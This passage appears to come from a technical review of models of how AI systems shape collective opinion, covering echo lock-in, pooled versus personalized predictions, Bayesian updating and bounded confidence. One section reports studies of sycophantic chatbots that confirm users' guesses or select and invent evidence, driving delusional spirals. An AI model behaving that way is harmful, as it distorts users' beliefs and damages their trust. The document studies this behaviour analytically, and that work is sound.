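Most of the results assume perfect prediction, meaning that the platform's prediction for each person is exactly the opinion it last observed. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner prove that there is then exactly one stable state if the network is connected and at least one person keeps some attachment in step 2. They also prove that if everyone has the same β, the same λ and the same number of contacts, raising β lowers the variance in the stable state but doesn't change the average opinion.

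The test case shows why. Suppose people talk to a cross-section of the population until their opinions settle, so that each conversation multiplies distances from 0.5 by λ. Let *r* be the share of a person's original distance that survives in the stable state. The platform predicts an opinion at distance *r*, so the person enters the next conversation at distance (1 − β) + β*r* and leaves it at λ times that. In the stable state this must equal *r* again:

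*r* = λ[(1 − β) + β*r*], so *r* = λ(1 − β) / (1 − λβ)

With λ = 0.5, *r* is 0.5 without the platform and 0.33 at β = 0.5, and it tends to zero as β approaches 1. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner prove this limit for connected networks in general. When people are almost fully susceptible, they reach consensus even though each conversation on its own would leave them in disagreement.

### Pooled and personalized AI

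Abebe and Mendler-Dünner write in *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), an ELLIS Institute Tübingen summary for general readers, that even perfectly accurate predictions have a powerful homogenizing effect. In their model, this effect depends on conversation between peers. Without it, λ is effectively 1 and the equation becomes *r* = (1 − β) + β*r*. For any β below 1, the only solution is *r* = 1, which means people stay at their innate opinions because the platform just returns each person's own opinion to them.

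A pooled AI, which gives everyone the average opinion, brings opinions closer together whether or not people talk to each other. The share of the distance between opinions that remains is 1 − β if they don't talk and λ(1 − β) if they do. The table gives the final variance in the test case, with λ = 0.5 wherever people talk.

| Susceptibility β | Personalized, no contact | Personalized, contact | Pooled, no contact | Pooled, contact |
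|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

At β = 0.2, the personalized platform reduces the variance remaining after conversation by only about a fifth. A recommender system with good data on each user is closer to the personalized case, while a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same answer is closer to the pooled case. A model built for one of these systems may therefore predict the effects of the other poorly.

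Many real systems fall in between, because a platform lacks data on some users and has to extrapolate. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner model this by using the average of the observed people as the prediction for each unobserved person. Someone who ignores their friends completely can then still be influenced by them, because the friends' opinions shape the prediction that person receives.

They also study a platform that steers one person by always predicting the same chosen opinion for them. The influence spreads to others through conversation, and accurate predictions for everyone else reinforce it. In a fully connected group of ten people with λ = 0.5, the steering affects even a bystander who ignores the platform. In the model, this effect is 1.4 times as large when the other eight people have a susceptibility of 0.5 as when they have none, and 2.9 times as large when their susceptibility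 is 0.9.

Simulations on 2,163 users of the social network Pokec, with opinions about smoking taken from their profiles, gave a similar result. The variance of opinions fell towards zero over 30 rounds of retraining, whether the platform used perfect prediction, the plain average or one of two standard machine-learning methods. But the average susceptibility to the platform in these runs, 0.9, was assumed rather than measured, and it puts the simulated population close to the limit where the theory already predicts consensus.

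### Anchoring or slow averaging?

If a population still disagrees, its members may be anchored to their first opinions, or they may still be averaging slowly toward agreement. A short study can't separate the two rules, because they barely differ in the first two rounds. Over more rounds, simple averaging keeps closing 20% of the remaining gap to the AI, while anchored averaging closes 20%, then 15%, 11% and 7%. Such a slowdown is evidence for anchoring, but it would also appear if people gave the AI less attention over time.

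Comparing people with different histories distinguishes the two rules more clearly. Suppose two people both hold 0.3 today, but one started at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, and both see an AI report of 0.5. Simple averaging moves both to 0.34. With the anchored weights used above, the person who started at 0.1 stays at 0.3, and the other moves to 0.34.

Researchers can also remove the AI. Under simple averaging, people with no other contact then keep their current opinions, but under anchored averaging they drift back toward their first ones. If the weight they gave the AI passes to their current opinion, someone who had moved from 0.1 to 0.3 returns to 0.2 after about three rounds. The study would need to account for friends and news sources that might also pull people back.

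Evidence on long exposure to AI is only suggestive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks it moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Strong attachment to first opinions could explain why repeated exposure had so little effect, but it's also possible that users gave covert arguments little weight or that the subject seldom came up.

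Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments have validated anchored averaging in small and medium-sized groups. This supports the rule within a discussion but doesn't show that the anchor lasts for years. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a "concatenated" version, in which the opinions people hold at the end of one discussion become their anchors for the next. The platform model of Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner behaves the same way under perfect prediction at β = 1.

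If the test case restarts like this, with half the weight on the anchor and half on the AI, each discussion cuts the variance to a quarter, and five discussions leave about a thousandth of it. The same rule predicts lasting disagreement if anchors are permanent and near-consensus if they reset. An experiment that covers only one discussion can't distinguish the two versions, so researchers would have to bring the same people back weeks or months later and see whether they start from their original opinions or from where they left off.

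## Running the model with Bayesian updating

Neither averaging rule keeps track of how sure people are, but Bayesian updating does. When the question is about a quantity, a belief can consist of an estimate *x* and a precision *p*. When someone receives an independent estimate *y* with precision *r*, and errors follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' theorem gives:

new estimate = (*p* *x* + *r* *y*) / (*p* + *r*)

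new precision = *p* + *r*

Precision can be measured in readings, where a reading is, for example, a single measurement or first-hand experience. A precision of 10 is equivalent to ten readings.

The new estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights change as people learn. If someone's estimate has a precision of 1, evidence with a precision of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.2. The new estimate has a precision of 1.25, so the next piece of evidence with a precision of 0.25 gets a weight of one sixth.

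Both formulas require the new evidence to be independent of what the person already knows. A report that an AI compiles from people's own beliefs doesn't meet this requirement, so the outcome depends on whether people realize where the report comes from.

### People who know the source

Suppose the test case has 1,000 people, and each person's opinion is one independent reading of some quantity. They all know that the AI's first report is the plain average of the 1,000 readings, including their own. The report then contains all the information in the readings, so each person adopts 0.5 with a precision of 1,000. The variance of opinions falls from 0.08 to zero in one round. The second report is also 0.5, but people know that it contains nothing new, so their confidence stays the same.

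Diversity disappears completely, and faster than under simple averaging, but everyone holds the best estimate that the evidence allows, so this is not a failure. New evidence can still change the estimate. Suppose everyone takes a second reading, and these readings average 0.7. The reported average rises only to 0.5002, because each person weighs one new reading against the 1,000 old ones. But people who know how the report was produced can infer from this small rise that the new readings averaged 0.7, so they all move to 0.6.

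The result also depends on the five opinions being evidence about the quantity. If they are just different starting assumptions, the report contains no information about it. Bayesians who know this don't change their opinions, so the variance stays at 0.08.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two Bayesians must assign the same probability to an event if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. They don't have to share their evidence. The theorem concerns the probabilities of events, so it gives no reason to expect agreement on values.

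An example adapted from Aumann shows why common knowledge matters. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 and asks how likely it is to be 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Ann's answer is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, yet they disagree. Their answers aren't common knowledge, though, because Bob can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Ann wouldn't know Bob's answer. Now Bob announces his answer, so Ann learns that the number isn't 4. If it were 3, she would know it was 3 and answer 0. When she repeats 1/2, Bob learns that the number is 1 or 2 and changes his answer to 1/2.

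Under certain conditions, Bayesians will also reach agreement if the AI announces only the group's average, as it does in the test case. But McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, found that real people who saw a published summary of everyone's choices pooled their information only partly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When people talk in a network, they have to work out which evidence they have already heard. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) give each person one reading and let neighbours exchange estimates repeatedly. They prove that everyone reaches the plain average of all the readings in a limited number of rounds. This requires each person to know the structure of the whole network.

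Suppose Ann and Carol each talk only to Bob. Ann's reading is 0.2, Bob's is 0.4 and Carol's is 0.9, so the best estimate is their average, 0.5. After one round, Ann holds 0.3, the average of her reading and Bob's, and Bob holds 0.5. In the second round, Ann knows that Bob's 0.5 already includes her reading, so she adopts it with a precision of 3. If she instead treats Bob's estimate as independent of hers, she combines 0.3 at precision 2 with 0.5 at precision 3 and gets 0.42 with a precision of 5, although there are only three readings.

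*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) studies people who make this mistake in every round. Each person counts a reading once for every route by which it could have reached them. After ten rounds, Ann's precision is 5,741, and none of the three people has a basis for such confidence. Their estimates converge on 0.49, which is nearly right but slightly off because Bob's central position gives his reading about 1.4 times the weight of each of the others.

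People in the test case make the same mistake if they treat every report as fresh evidence. Suppose they do, and the AI reports its average with a quarter of the precision of a typical person's current belief. The weight on the AI is then 0.2 in every round, so opinions move exactly as they do under simple averaging. But the precision of people's beliefs grows by 25% per round, from 1 to about 9 after ten rounds and 70,000 after fifty. If everyone then takes a new reading and the readings average 0.7, opinions move by about 0.000003, compared with 0.1 for the people who knew the source.

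### The threshold for lock-in

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, each person takes a new reading of a fixed, unknown quantity every round. Everyone keeps a private belief, based only on their own readings, and an aggregate belief, which combines the private one with the AI's latest report. The AI pools everyone's aggregate beliefs and broadcasts the result.

A trust matrix **W** lists how much each agent, human or AI, trusts each of the others. An entry of 0 means that an agent ignores the other's belief, 1 means that it accepts the stated precision in full, and a value in between discounts that precision. If **p** lists everyone's private precision and **q** their aggregate precision, then:

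**q**(t+1) = **p**(t+1) + **W** **q**(t)

In the main example, the AI's trust in each person is λ₁, each person's trust in the AI is λ₂, and people don't talk to each other. *N* includes the AI, so there are *N* − 1 people. The AI adds up their precisions, discounted by λ₁, and each person adopts the total, discounted by λ₂. After two rounds, people's precision comes back to them multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and they mistake it for independent evidence. The returning precision shrinks with each cycle if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

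With 100 people, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 if mutual trust is 0.09, and 1.21 if it is 0.11. The table gives the precision of each person's aggregate belief, measured in readings, if the AI takes no readings of its own.

| Round | One person's readings | The whole group's readings | Precision at trust 0.09 | Precision at trust 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 23 | 40 |
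| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 219 | 6,149 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 | 755,684 |

The precision from fresh evidence grows linearly, but at a trust of 0.11 the echo grows by 21% every two rounds and eventually far outweighs it. By round 100, the average belief counts a reading from the first round about 66,000 times and one from the latest round once. At a trust of 0.09, the count for old readings levels off at about 5.3. All but the most recent readings then have nearly equal weight, so the average still approaches the truth. People discount each other so heavily that they are even less confident than they could be, with a precision of 481 when the group has taken 10,000 readings.

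Qiu and colleagues prove that people's aggregate beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is higher. For other trust matrices, the same threshold applies to the spectral radius, the factor by which repeated multiplication by **W** eventually scales a belief's precision. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate. This must be a slip, because the proof concerns the aggregate belief, and the private estimate is a plain average of a person's own readings, which always converges to the truth.

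A "false" belief in this theorem can be very close to the truth. At a trust of 0.11, the final belief effectively rests on about 21 rounds of readings from 100 people, so its typical error is about a fiftieth of the error in a single reading. The greater danger is that people can't respond if the facts change. Suppose the true value is 0.5 for the first 100 rounds and then becomes 0.7. By round 200, the average belief at a trust of 0.09 is 0.596, close to the 0.6 that weighting all readings equally would give. At a trust of 0.11, the average is still 0.500, so beliefs are fully locked in.

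The threshold exists only because people in this model replace the AI's old report with the new one. If they added each report to what they had already concluded, as in the test case above, any trust above zero would produce exponential growth.

If each person subtracted their own contribution from the AI's report, the product would fall only from 1.21 to 1.20, because the other 99 people's beliefs also contain the AI's earlier reports. A developer could break the loop by training the AI only on what people believed before they consulted it.

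Population size matters too. With a million users, mutual trust above 0.001 is enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution in a footnote that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so a poll of 5 million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If λ₁ falls in inverse proportion to the number of people, so that the AI presents its pooled view as no more precise than one person's, the product equals λ₂ at any population size. Lock-in then occurs only if people give the AI's report more weight than its stated precision warrants.

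Qiu and colleagues also leave out people's attempts to check facts and what an AI learns independently of people, and they consider it an open question how these forces interact with the loop. More readings of the same kind would not prevent lock-in in the model, because the threshold doesn't depend on how precise the readings are. To prevent it, fact-checking would have to reduce people's trust in the AI or the AI's reliance on what people say. In an appendix, they show that lock-in can still occur if trust differs between people and changes slowly, as long as the corresponding product stays above some constant greater than 1. They don't estimate λ₁ and λ₂ in either their simulations with language models or their study of chat logs, so it remains unknown which side of the threshold real populations are on.

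### A chatbot that agrees with its user

An AI can also mislead Bayesians without pooling other people's views, if it is sycophantic and agrees with users at the expense of the truth. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who states a hypothesis and receives examples that fit it, but mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. They prove that each such user grows more confident, but that on average users get no closer to the truth. If every user initially gives a false hypothesis a probability of 40%, about 40% of users end up convinced of it.

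They also asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three are even. A chatbot supplied further examples. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. When the chatbot was instructed to confirm people's guesses, 8.4% found it, about the same as with the default. Dropout was highest in the random group, which may have affected the comparison. The experiment shows that selective examples hinder discovery, but it doesn't test Bayes' theorem, because people who see only examples that fit their guess would struggle to correct it under almost any updating rule.

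*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models longer conversations. In delusional spiraling, a user becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after talking to a chatbot at length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in real logs of such conversations, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages.

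The simulated user is unsure whether a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, is true. In the simulations it is true, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion at random, with probabilities that match their current belief.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with a probability of 0.6.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever reply most strengthens the opinion that the user just stated, even if it has to invent evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
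4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem.

The user starts out 50% sure that the claim is false, and each conversation lasts up to 100 rounds. A "catastrophic" spiral occurs if the user ever becomes 99% sure that it is false. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each reply changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a spiral requires 12 more replies against the claim than for it. With an impartial chatbot, this has a probability of at most (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. At π = 1, the spiral rate is 50%, because the user starts out undecided and the chatbot's replies don't depend on the truth. Even at π = 0.1, spirals are significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.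 A chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also causes spirals, but fewer than a sycophantic one at every π above zero.

Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. The chance that at least one piece of evidence points the wrong way is 64% with two pieces and over 99% with ten. The simulations use two, so they probably understate the effect of a truthful but selective chatbot that can draw on the whole internet.

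An informed user knows exactly how the chatbot picks its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). This user starts by treating all values of π as equally likely and learns about π and the claim together. Spirals become much rarer, but they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. They decline as π rises from about 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A chatbot that selects true facts misleads informed users more often than one that invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

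Probability theory limits how often informed users can spiral. When the claim is true, the odds they give to its being false start at 1 and average 1 in every later round, across conversations with all values of π. The odds can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. This means informed users spiral in at most about 1% of conversations overall, although the rate can be higher at particular values of π. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

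*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites the model as evidence that sycophancy can cause delusional spiraling even in an ideally rational user. This is correct, but the high rates occur only among naive users, who reason correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot.

This outcome can also arise without Bayes' theorem. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) instead describes the user's beliefs with differential equations and random noise, and also finds two stable outcomes, one of them delusional. Using the theorem doesn't by itself produce false confidence, since people who know the source of a pooled report reach the best available estimate. The errors come from mistaking an echo for independent evidence, or from a chatbot that selects what its user sees. A prediction about "Bayesian users" is therefore incomplete until the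 modeller specifies what those users believe about the source of the AI's answers.

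## Limiting influence to views close to one's own

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that models of social influence almost always end in universal agreement, and asked what assumptions would produce the divided communities that surveys find. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, call bounded confidence the most widely studied answer. In these models, people average only the opinions within a set distance of their own, called the confidence bound ε. The basic models give everyone the same bound, although real people's bounds may well differ.

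### Two versions of the rule

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, which Hegselmann and Krause explored in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), everyone updates at the same time:

*x*ᵢ(t+1) = average of all *x*ⱼ(t) for which |*x*ⱼ(t) − *x*ᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

The average includes the person's own opinion. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most one half:

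*x*ᵢ(t+1) = *x*ᵢ(t) + μ [*x*ⱼ(t) − *x*ᵢ(t)]

The two versions can give different results from the same start. Suppose three people hold 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the bound is 0.25. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the outer two move to 0.4 and 0.6 in the first round, and all three reach 0.5 in the second. Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule with μ = 0.5, if the person at 0.5 first interacts with the person at 0.3, both move to 0.4. The third person is then 0.3 away from them, which exceeds the bound, so nobody moves again. With μ = 0.1, the person in the middle would have moved only to 0.48, which is still close enough to influence the person at 0.7.

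### How clusters form

Hegselmann and Krause traced how a population splits. People near the ends of the scale have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards first. They bunch together and attract people from thinly populated areas nearby. People just below the centre then drift down, and people just above it drift up. If the gap between these two groups grows wider than ε, the population splits, and under this rule the split is permanent. In single runs with 625 random starting opinions, 38 distinct opinions remained when ε was 0.01, two when it was 0.15 and one when it was 0.25.

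People can reach consensus even if they talk only to those who started with similar views. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues simulated 100 people with permanent links to everyone whose starting opinion was within 0.15 of their own. They reached consensus because each was linked to others with slightly different contacts. When people dropped a contact as soon as their two opinions were more than 0.15 apart, stable clusters formed.

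The bound needed for agreement depends on the version of the rule, on who can meet whom, and on what counts as agreement. The table combines results from Lorenz (2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*) and Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021, *The bridges to consensus*). All the results are for large populations whose opinions start evenly spread from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Who can meet | Outcome | Smallest bound |
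|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann-Krause | Everyone | One dominant cluster | About 0.19 |
| Hegselmann-Krause | Each person's 12 nearest neighbours on a grid | One dominant cluster | About 0.08 |
| Hegselmann-Krause | The same grid | Complete unanimity | About 0.5 |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | Everyone | One large central cluster, with tiny ones at the edges | About 0.27 |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | Everyone | Complete unanimity | 0.5 |

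Below these values, the number of large clusters in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down. A bound of 0.15 gives about three.

### The test case with a bound

In the test case, people hear only the AI, which reports 0.5. People whose opinions are within ε of this value give it a weight of 0.2, and the others ignore it. The table shows the opinions that the groups approach in the long run.

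| Bound | Final opinions | Variance | Range | Distinct positions | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Unchanged | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 0.25 | 20% at 0.1, 60% at 0.5, 20% at 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 0.45 | Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a bound of 0.25, the three middle groups merge and the outer two never move. How much diversity this removes depends on the measure. Variance falls by only 20% because most of it came from the outer groups, the range doesn't change, and two of the five positions disappear. At a bound of 0.45, the AI can influence everyone, so the rule is the same as simple averaging.

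Replacing the AI with a cross-section of other people makes a difference under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, although it made none under simple averaging. Without an AI, and with a bound of 0.25, all five groups merge at 0.5 within five rounds. People at 0.1 are too far from those at 0.5 to be influenced by them directly, but those at 0.3 are close enough to draw them inwards. An AI that gives everyone the same central answer doesn't provide these intermediate views, so if it replaces conversation, it can leave people with the most extreme views where they were.

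The bound also affects how people respond to new evidence. Suppose the population has settled at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with a bound of 0.25, and good evidence leads the AI to report 0.7 from then on. The groups at 0.5 and 0.9, which make up 80% of the population, are within the bound and move to 0.7. If the AI reports 0.8 instead, the 60% at 0.5 ignore it, but they would reach 0.8 if the AI reported 0.7 first and 0.8 later. A test for lock-in under this rule therefore has to try corrections of different sizes, because a population that ignores a large correction may accept the same change in two steps.

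### A language model among the neighbours

Li, Su and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to add a language model to the Hegselmann-Krause rule in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*. They divided the population into three groups. Non-users average the opinions of contacts within their bound. Partial users do the same but include the AI when its opinion is within the bound. Full users adopt the AI's opinion. The model also includes stubbornness, extra weight for well-connected people and random outside events. The AI's opinion is fixed, so influence runs only from the AI to people.

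Li and colleagues ran 7,986 combinations of settings 100 times each. The average opinion shifted towards the AI's opinion, and no other setting was significantly related to this shift. Opinions in their model run from −1 to 1, so their bounds must be halved to compare them with those above. On the 0-to-1 scale, the number of clusters fell quickly as the bound rose to about 0.2 and slowly after that.

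Their most striking result is that partial reliance on AI increases diversity. The standard deviation of opinions was 0.370 when everyone was a partial user, 38.6% higher than the 0.267 when nobody used the AI. It was zero when everyone relied on the AI fully.

The test case shows how a fixed AI can have this effect. If the AI always reports 0.9 and the bound is 0.25, it attracts only the group at 0.7. The variance then rises from 0.08 to 0.102 because that group moves away from the centre. Li and colleagues also found that the spread of opinions was smallest when the AI's opinion matched the population's initial average. An AI that learns from the whole population would tend to be near that average, so the gain in diversity they found may not carry over to the human-AI loop.

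Li and colleagues also report that diversity is greatest when non-users, partial users and full users are in a ratio of about 4:12:1. This ratio comes from the runs with the most clusters, in which the bound was zero. At that bound, people ignore every opinion that differs from their own, so the updating formulas for non-users and partial users are the same. The split between those two groups is therefore weak evidence about how many people should use AI. When Li and colleagues measured diversity by standard deviation instead, the most diverse mix was roughly a third of each group.

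### An algorithm that picks similar partners

An algorithm can also affect opinions without holding one, by choosing who meets whom. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) adds this selection to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. The chance that a person meets someone whose opinion is at distance *d* from their own is proportional to *d*^(−γ), where γ is the strength of the algorithm's bias towards similar partners. At γ = 0, all partners are equally likely. At γ = 1, someone 0.05 away is ten times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.5 away, and at γ = 1.6, about forty times as likely.

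In simulations with 500 people, this selection split populations that would otherwise have agreed. At a bound of 0.32, the average number of clusters rose from one without the algorithm to nearly two at γ = 1.6. At a bound of 0.2, where there were already two clusters, the average rose towards three.

The algorithm also slowed the settling of opinions. At a bound of 0.4, the time until opinions settled grew roughly as e^(γ^3.4), which makes it almost three times as long at γ = 1 as at γ = 0, and about 140 times as long at γ = 1.6. Opinions settle more slowly because meetings between people who already hold similar views change those views less. This slowdown does not depend on bounded confidence. When Sîrbu and colleagues set the bound to 1, so that anyone could influence anyone, the population always reached consensus, but many clusters coexisted for a long time first. Observing such a population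 only briefly would suggest lasting fragmentation. The prediction of slower agreement therefore depends less on the updating rule than the prediction of permanent clusters does.

In *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two people become more likely to meet again after a compromise and less likely after a meeting in which neither changes their opinion. The model contains no AI, but a recommender that learned from successful contacts might follow a similar rule. Thompsky and colleagues prove that the weight on a link tends to 1 if the two people end up in the same opinion cluster and to 0 if they don't. When the confidence bound was small, this learning made opinions settle faster in dense networks but more slowly in sparse ones. An algorithm that favours agreeable contacts therefore doesn't always delay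 the settling of opinions, and its effect depends on how it learns and how many contacts people have.

### A sharp cut-off or a gradual one

Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues gave each opinion beyond the bound a 0.001 chance of having an influence anyway. All the clusters then merged, even when the bound was very narrow.

The same thing happens in the test case. Suppose people outside the bound of 0.25 still listen to the AI once in a thousand rounds. Someone at 0.1 starts 0.4 away from the AI's report. Each time they listen, the distance shrinks by a fifth, to 0.32, then 0.256, then 0.205. After the third time, they are within the bound and move to 0.5 like everyone else. Getting within the bound takes 3,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if a round is a day. The prediction of permanent disagreement fails, but a prediction for the next year would hardly change.

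Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues also replaced the sharp cut-off with a chance of influence that declines smoothly with distance. In the steepest case they describe, two people whose opinions are 0.4 apart have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of influencing each other in a given round. Runs stopped after 5,000 rounds still showed a variety of opinions, but only because they had ended too early. When the researchers let 20 such populations run on, all reached consensus, after about 30,000 rounds on average.

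The clusters return, even when people sometimes listen beyond the bound, if each person also has a 10% chance per round of switching to a completely random opinion. The clusters then persist, losing and gaining members at about the same rate. At a 50% chance they disappear, because people switch too often for groups to form. These random switches could represent outside influences or turnover in the population. Whether the model predicts lasting clusters thus depends on whether people sometimes listen beyond the bound and how often they switch opinions at random, two small details that a modeller might easily leave out.

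### Starting opinions and networks

Almost all the known thresholds come from populations that start out evenly spread. Sîrbu and colleagues removed people with views around 0.5 from the starting population and found that consensus then required a larger bound. In the test case, moving a tenth of the population from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the AI's first report to 0.42. With a bound of 0.25, the group at 0.7 is then too far from the report to be influenced by it. Only the groups at 0.3 and 0.5 merge, at 0.43, which leaves four positions instead of three.

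Networks can make agreement easier or harder, depending on how one defines agreement. Starnini and colleagues give 0.5 as the Hegselmann-Krause threshold in large networks where people have few contacts, compared with about 0.2 when everyone can meet. But the 0.5 threshold is for unanimity, which a few holdouts can prevent. Schawe and colleagues measured the size of the largest cluster. In one run on a grid of 16,384 people with a bound of 0.15, 89% ended up with the same opinion, although a fully mixed population would have split at that bound. People who linked different clusters gradually brought them together, which took almost 5,000 rounds in this run. On random networks, the bound needed for a dominant cluster appears to fall to zero as the population grows.

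### Signs of an artifact

A small change in the bound sometimes changes the outcome completely. In the test case with an AI, 80% of the variance remains at a bound of 0.39 and none at 0.41, because the two outer groups both come within reach at 0.4. This jump is an artifact of starting everyone at one of five points. If people start out evenly spread over the whole scale, the share of variance that remains is 1 − 8ε³ for a bound ε up to 0.5, which falls only from 53% to 45% between the same two bounds.

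The effect is even larger if people talk to each other instead of to the AI. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, all five groups stay where they are at any bound below 0.2, but at exactly 0.2 they merge into one within six rounds. With six equal groups at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a bound of 0.2 produces two camps instead of one.

Rounding errors can also change the outcome. Most programs store decimals in binary, and in the usual format 0.9 − 0.7 comes out as 0.20000000000000007. At a bound of 0.2, such a program treats the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 as too far apart to influence each other. The group at 0.9 never moves, and the other four merge at 0.4. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, concludes that a full analysis of the model needs exact fractions. He also corrects the impression he and Krause gave in 2002 that the transitions are smooth. He calls them "wild, chaotic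 and non-monotonic", and a population that reaches consensus at one bound may not reach it at a larger one.

How a program divides the scale may have a similar effect. Lorenz found a consensus threshold of 0.19 for the Hegselmann-Krause model with the scale divided into 1,001 bins, while an earlier study with 1,000 bins found 0.22. An odd number of bins keeps the people in the centre together in one bin, while an even number splits them between two bins that can separate. The two studies also treated time differently, which may explain part of the gap.

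Some jumps remain in very large simulations without bins, so the model itself produces them. In a fully mixed population of 16,384, Schawe and colleagues saw the largest cluster grow from about a quarter of the population to about half when they raised the bound from 0.11 to 0.12. Fewer than 1% of the people, those who could still hear both central clusters, caused the two to merge. The jumps did not occur when people could talk only to their contacts in a network.

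A modeller can check for such problems by changing the bound by 0.01, adding a few people, drawing new starting opinions and running the simulation ten times as long. If the number of clusters changes in these checks, the model supports at most a range of outcomes, because any bound estimated from data will have some error.

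## Letting people reject or react against the AI

Under bounded confidence, people ignore an AI whose answer is too far from their own opinion. They might instead move away from the answer, or judge it by the political side it seems to come from. These reactions lead to different predictions, though papers often treat them as the same.

### Discounting, rejecting and moving away

One formula covers all of them. If *x* is a person's opinion and *a* is the AI's report, then with the usual weight of 0.2:

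*x*(t+1) = *x*(t) + 0.2 *w* [*a*(t) − *x*(t)]

When *w* = 1, the update is simple averaging. A person who discounts the AI has a *w* between 0 and 1 and moves towards the report, but less far. A person who rejects the AI has a *w* of 0 and does not move. A negative *w* produces repulsion, moving the person away from the report.

In the table, the test case's three middle groups fully accept the AI's report, and only the groups at 0.1 and 0.9 react differently.

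| Reaction of the outer groups | *w* | The 0.1 group after one round | Variance after 10 rounds | Final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Discounting | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Moving away | −1 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Discounting delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. Evidence that people move less towards an opposed source therefore doesn't support a prediction of lasting division. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language models playing social media users moved an average of 0.23 towards an opposed sender after a neutral post, but only 0.06 when the post included a dismissive sentence. That sentence removed about three quarters of the influence but didn't reverse it.

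Modellers also have to decide what *w* depends on. *Polarization on Social Media* uses *w* = 1 − γ*d*, where *d* is the distance between the two opinions. If γ is between 0 and 1, people give less weight to distant views. If γ is above 1, they move away from views more than 1/γ from their own. An extra term can make *w* fall faster when the source belongs to another group.

### Protecting one's place in a group

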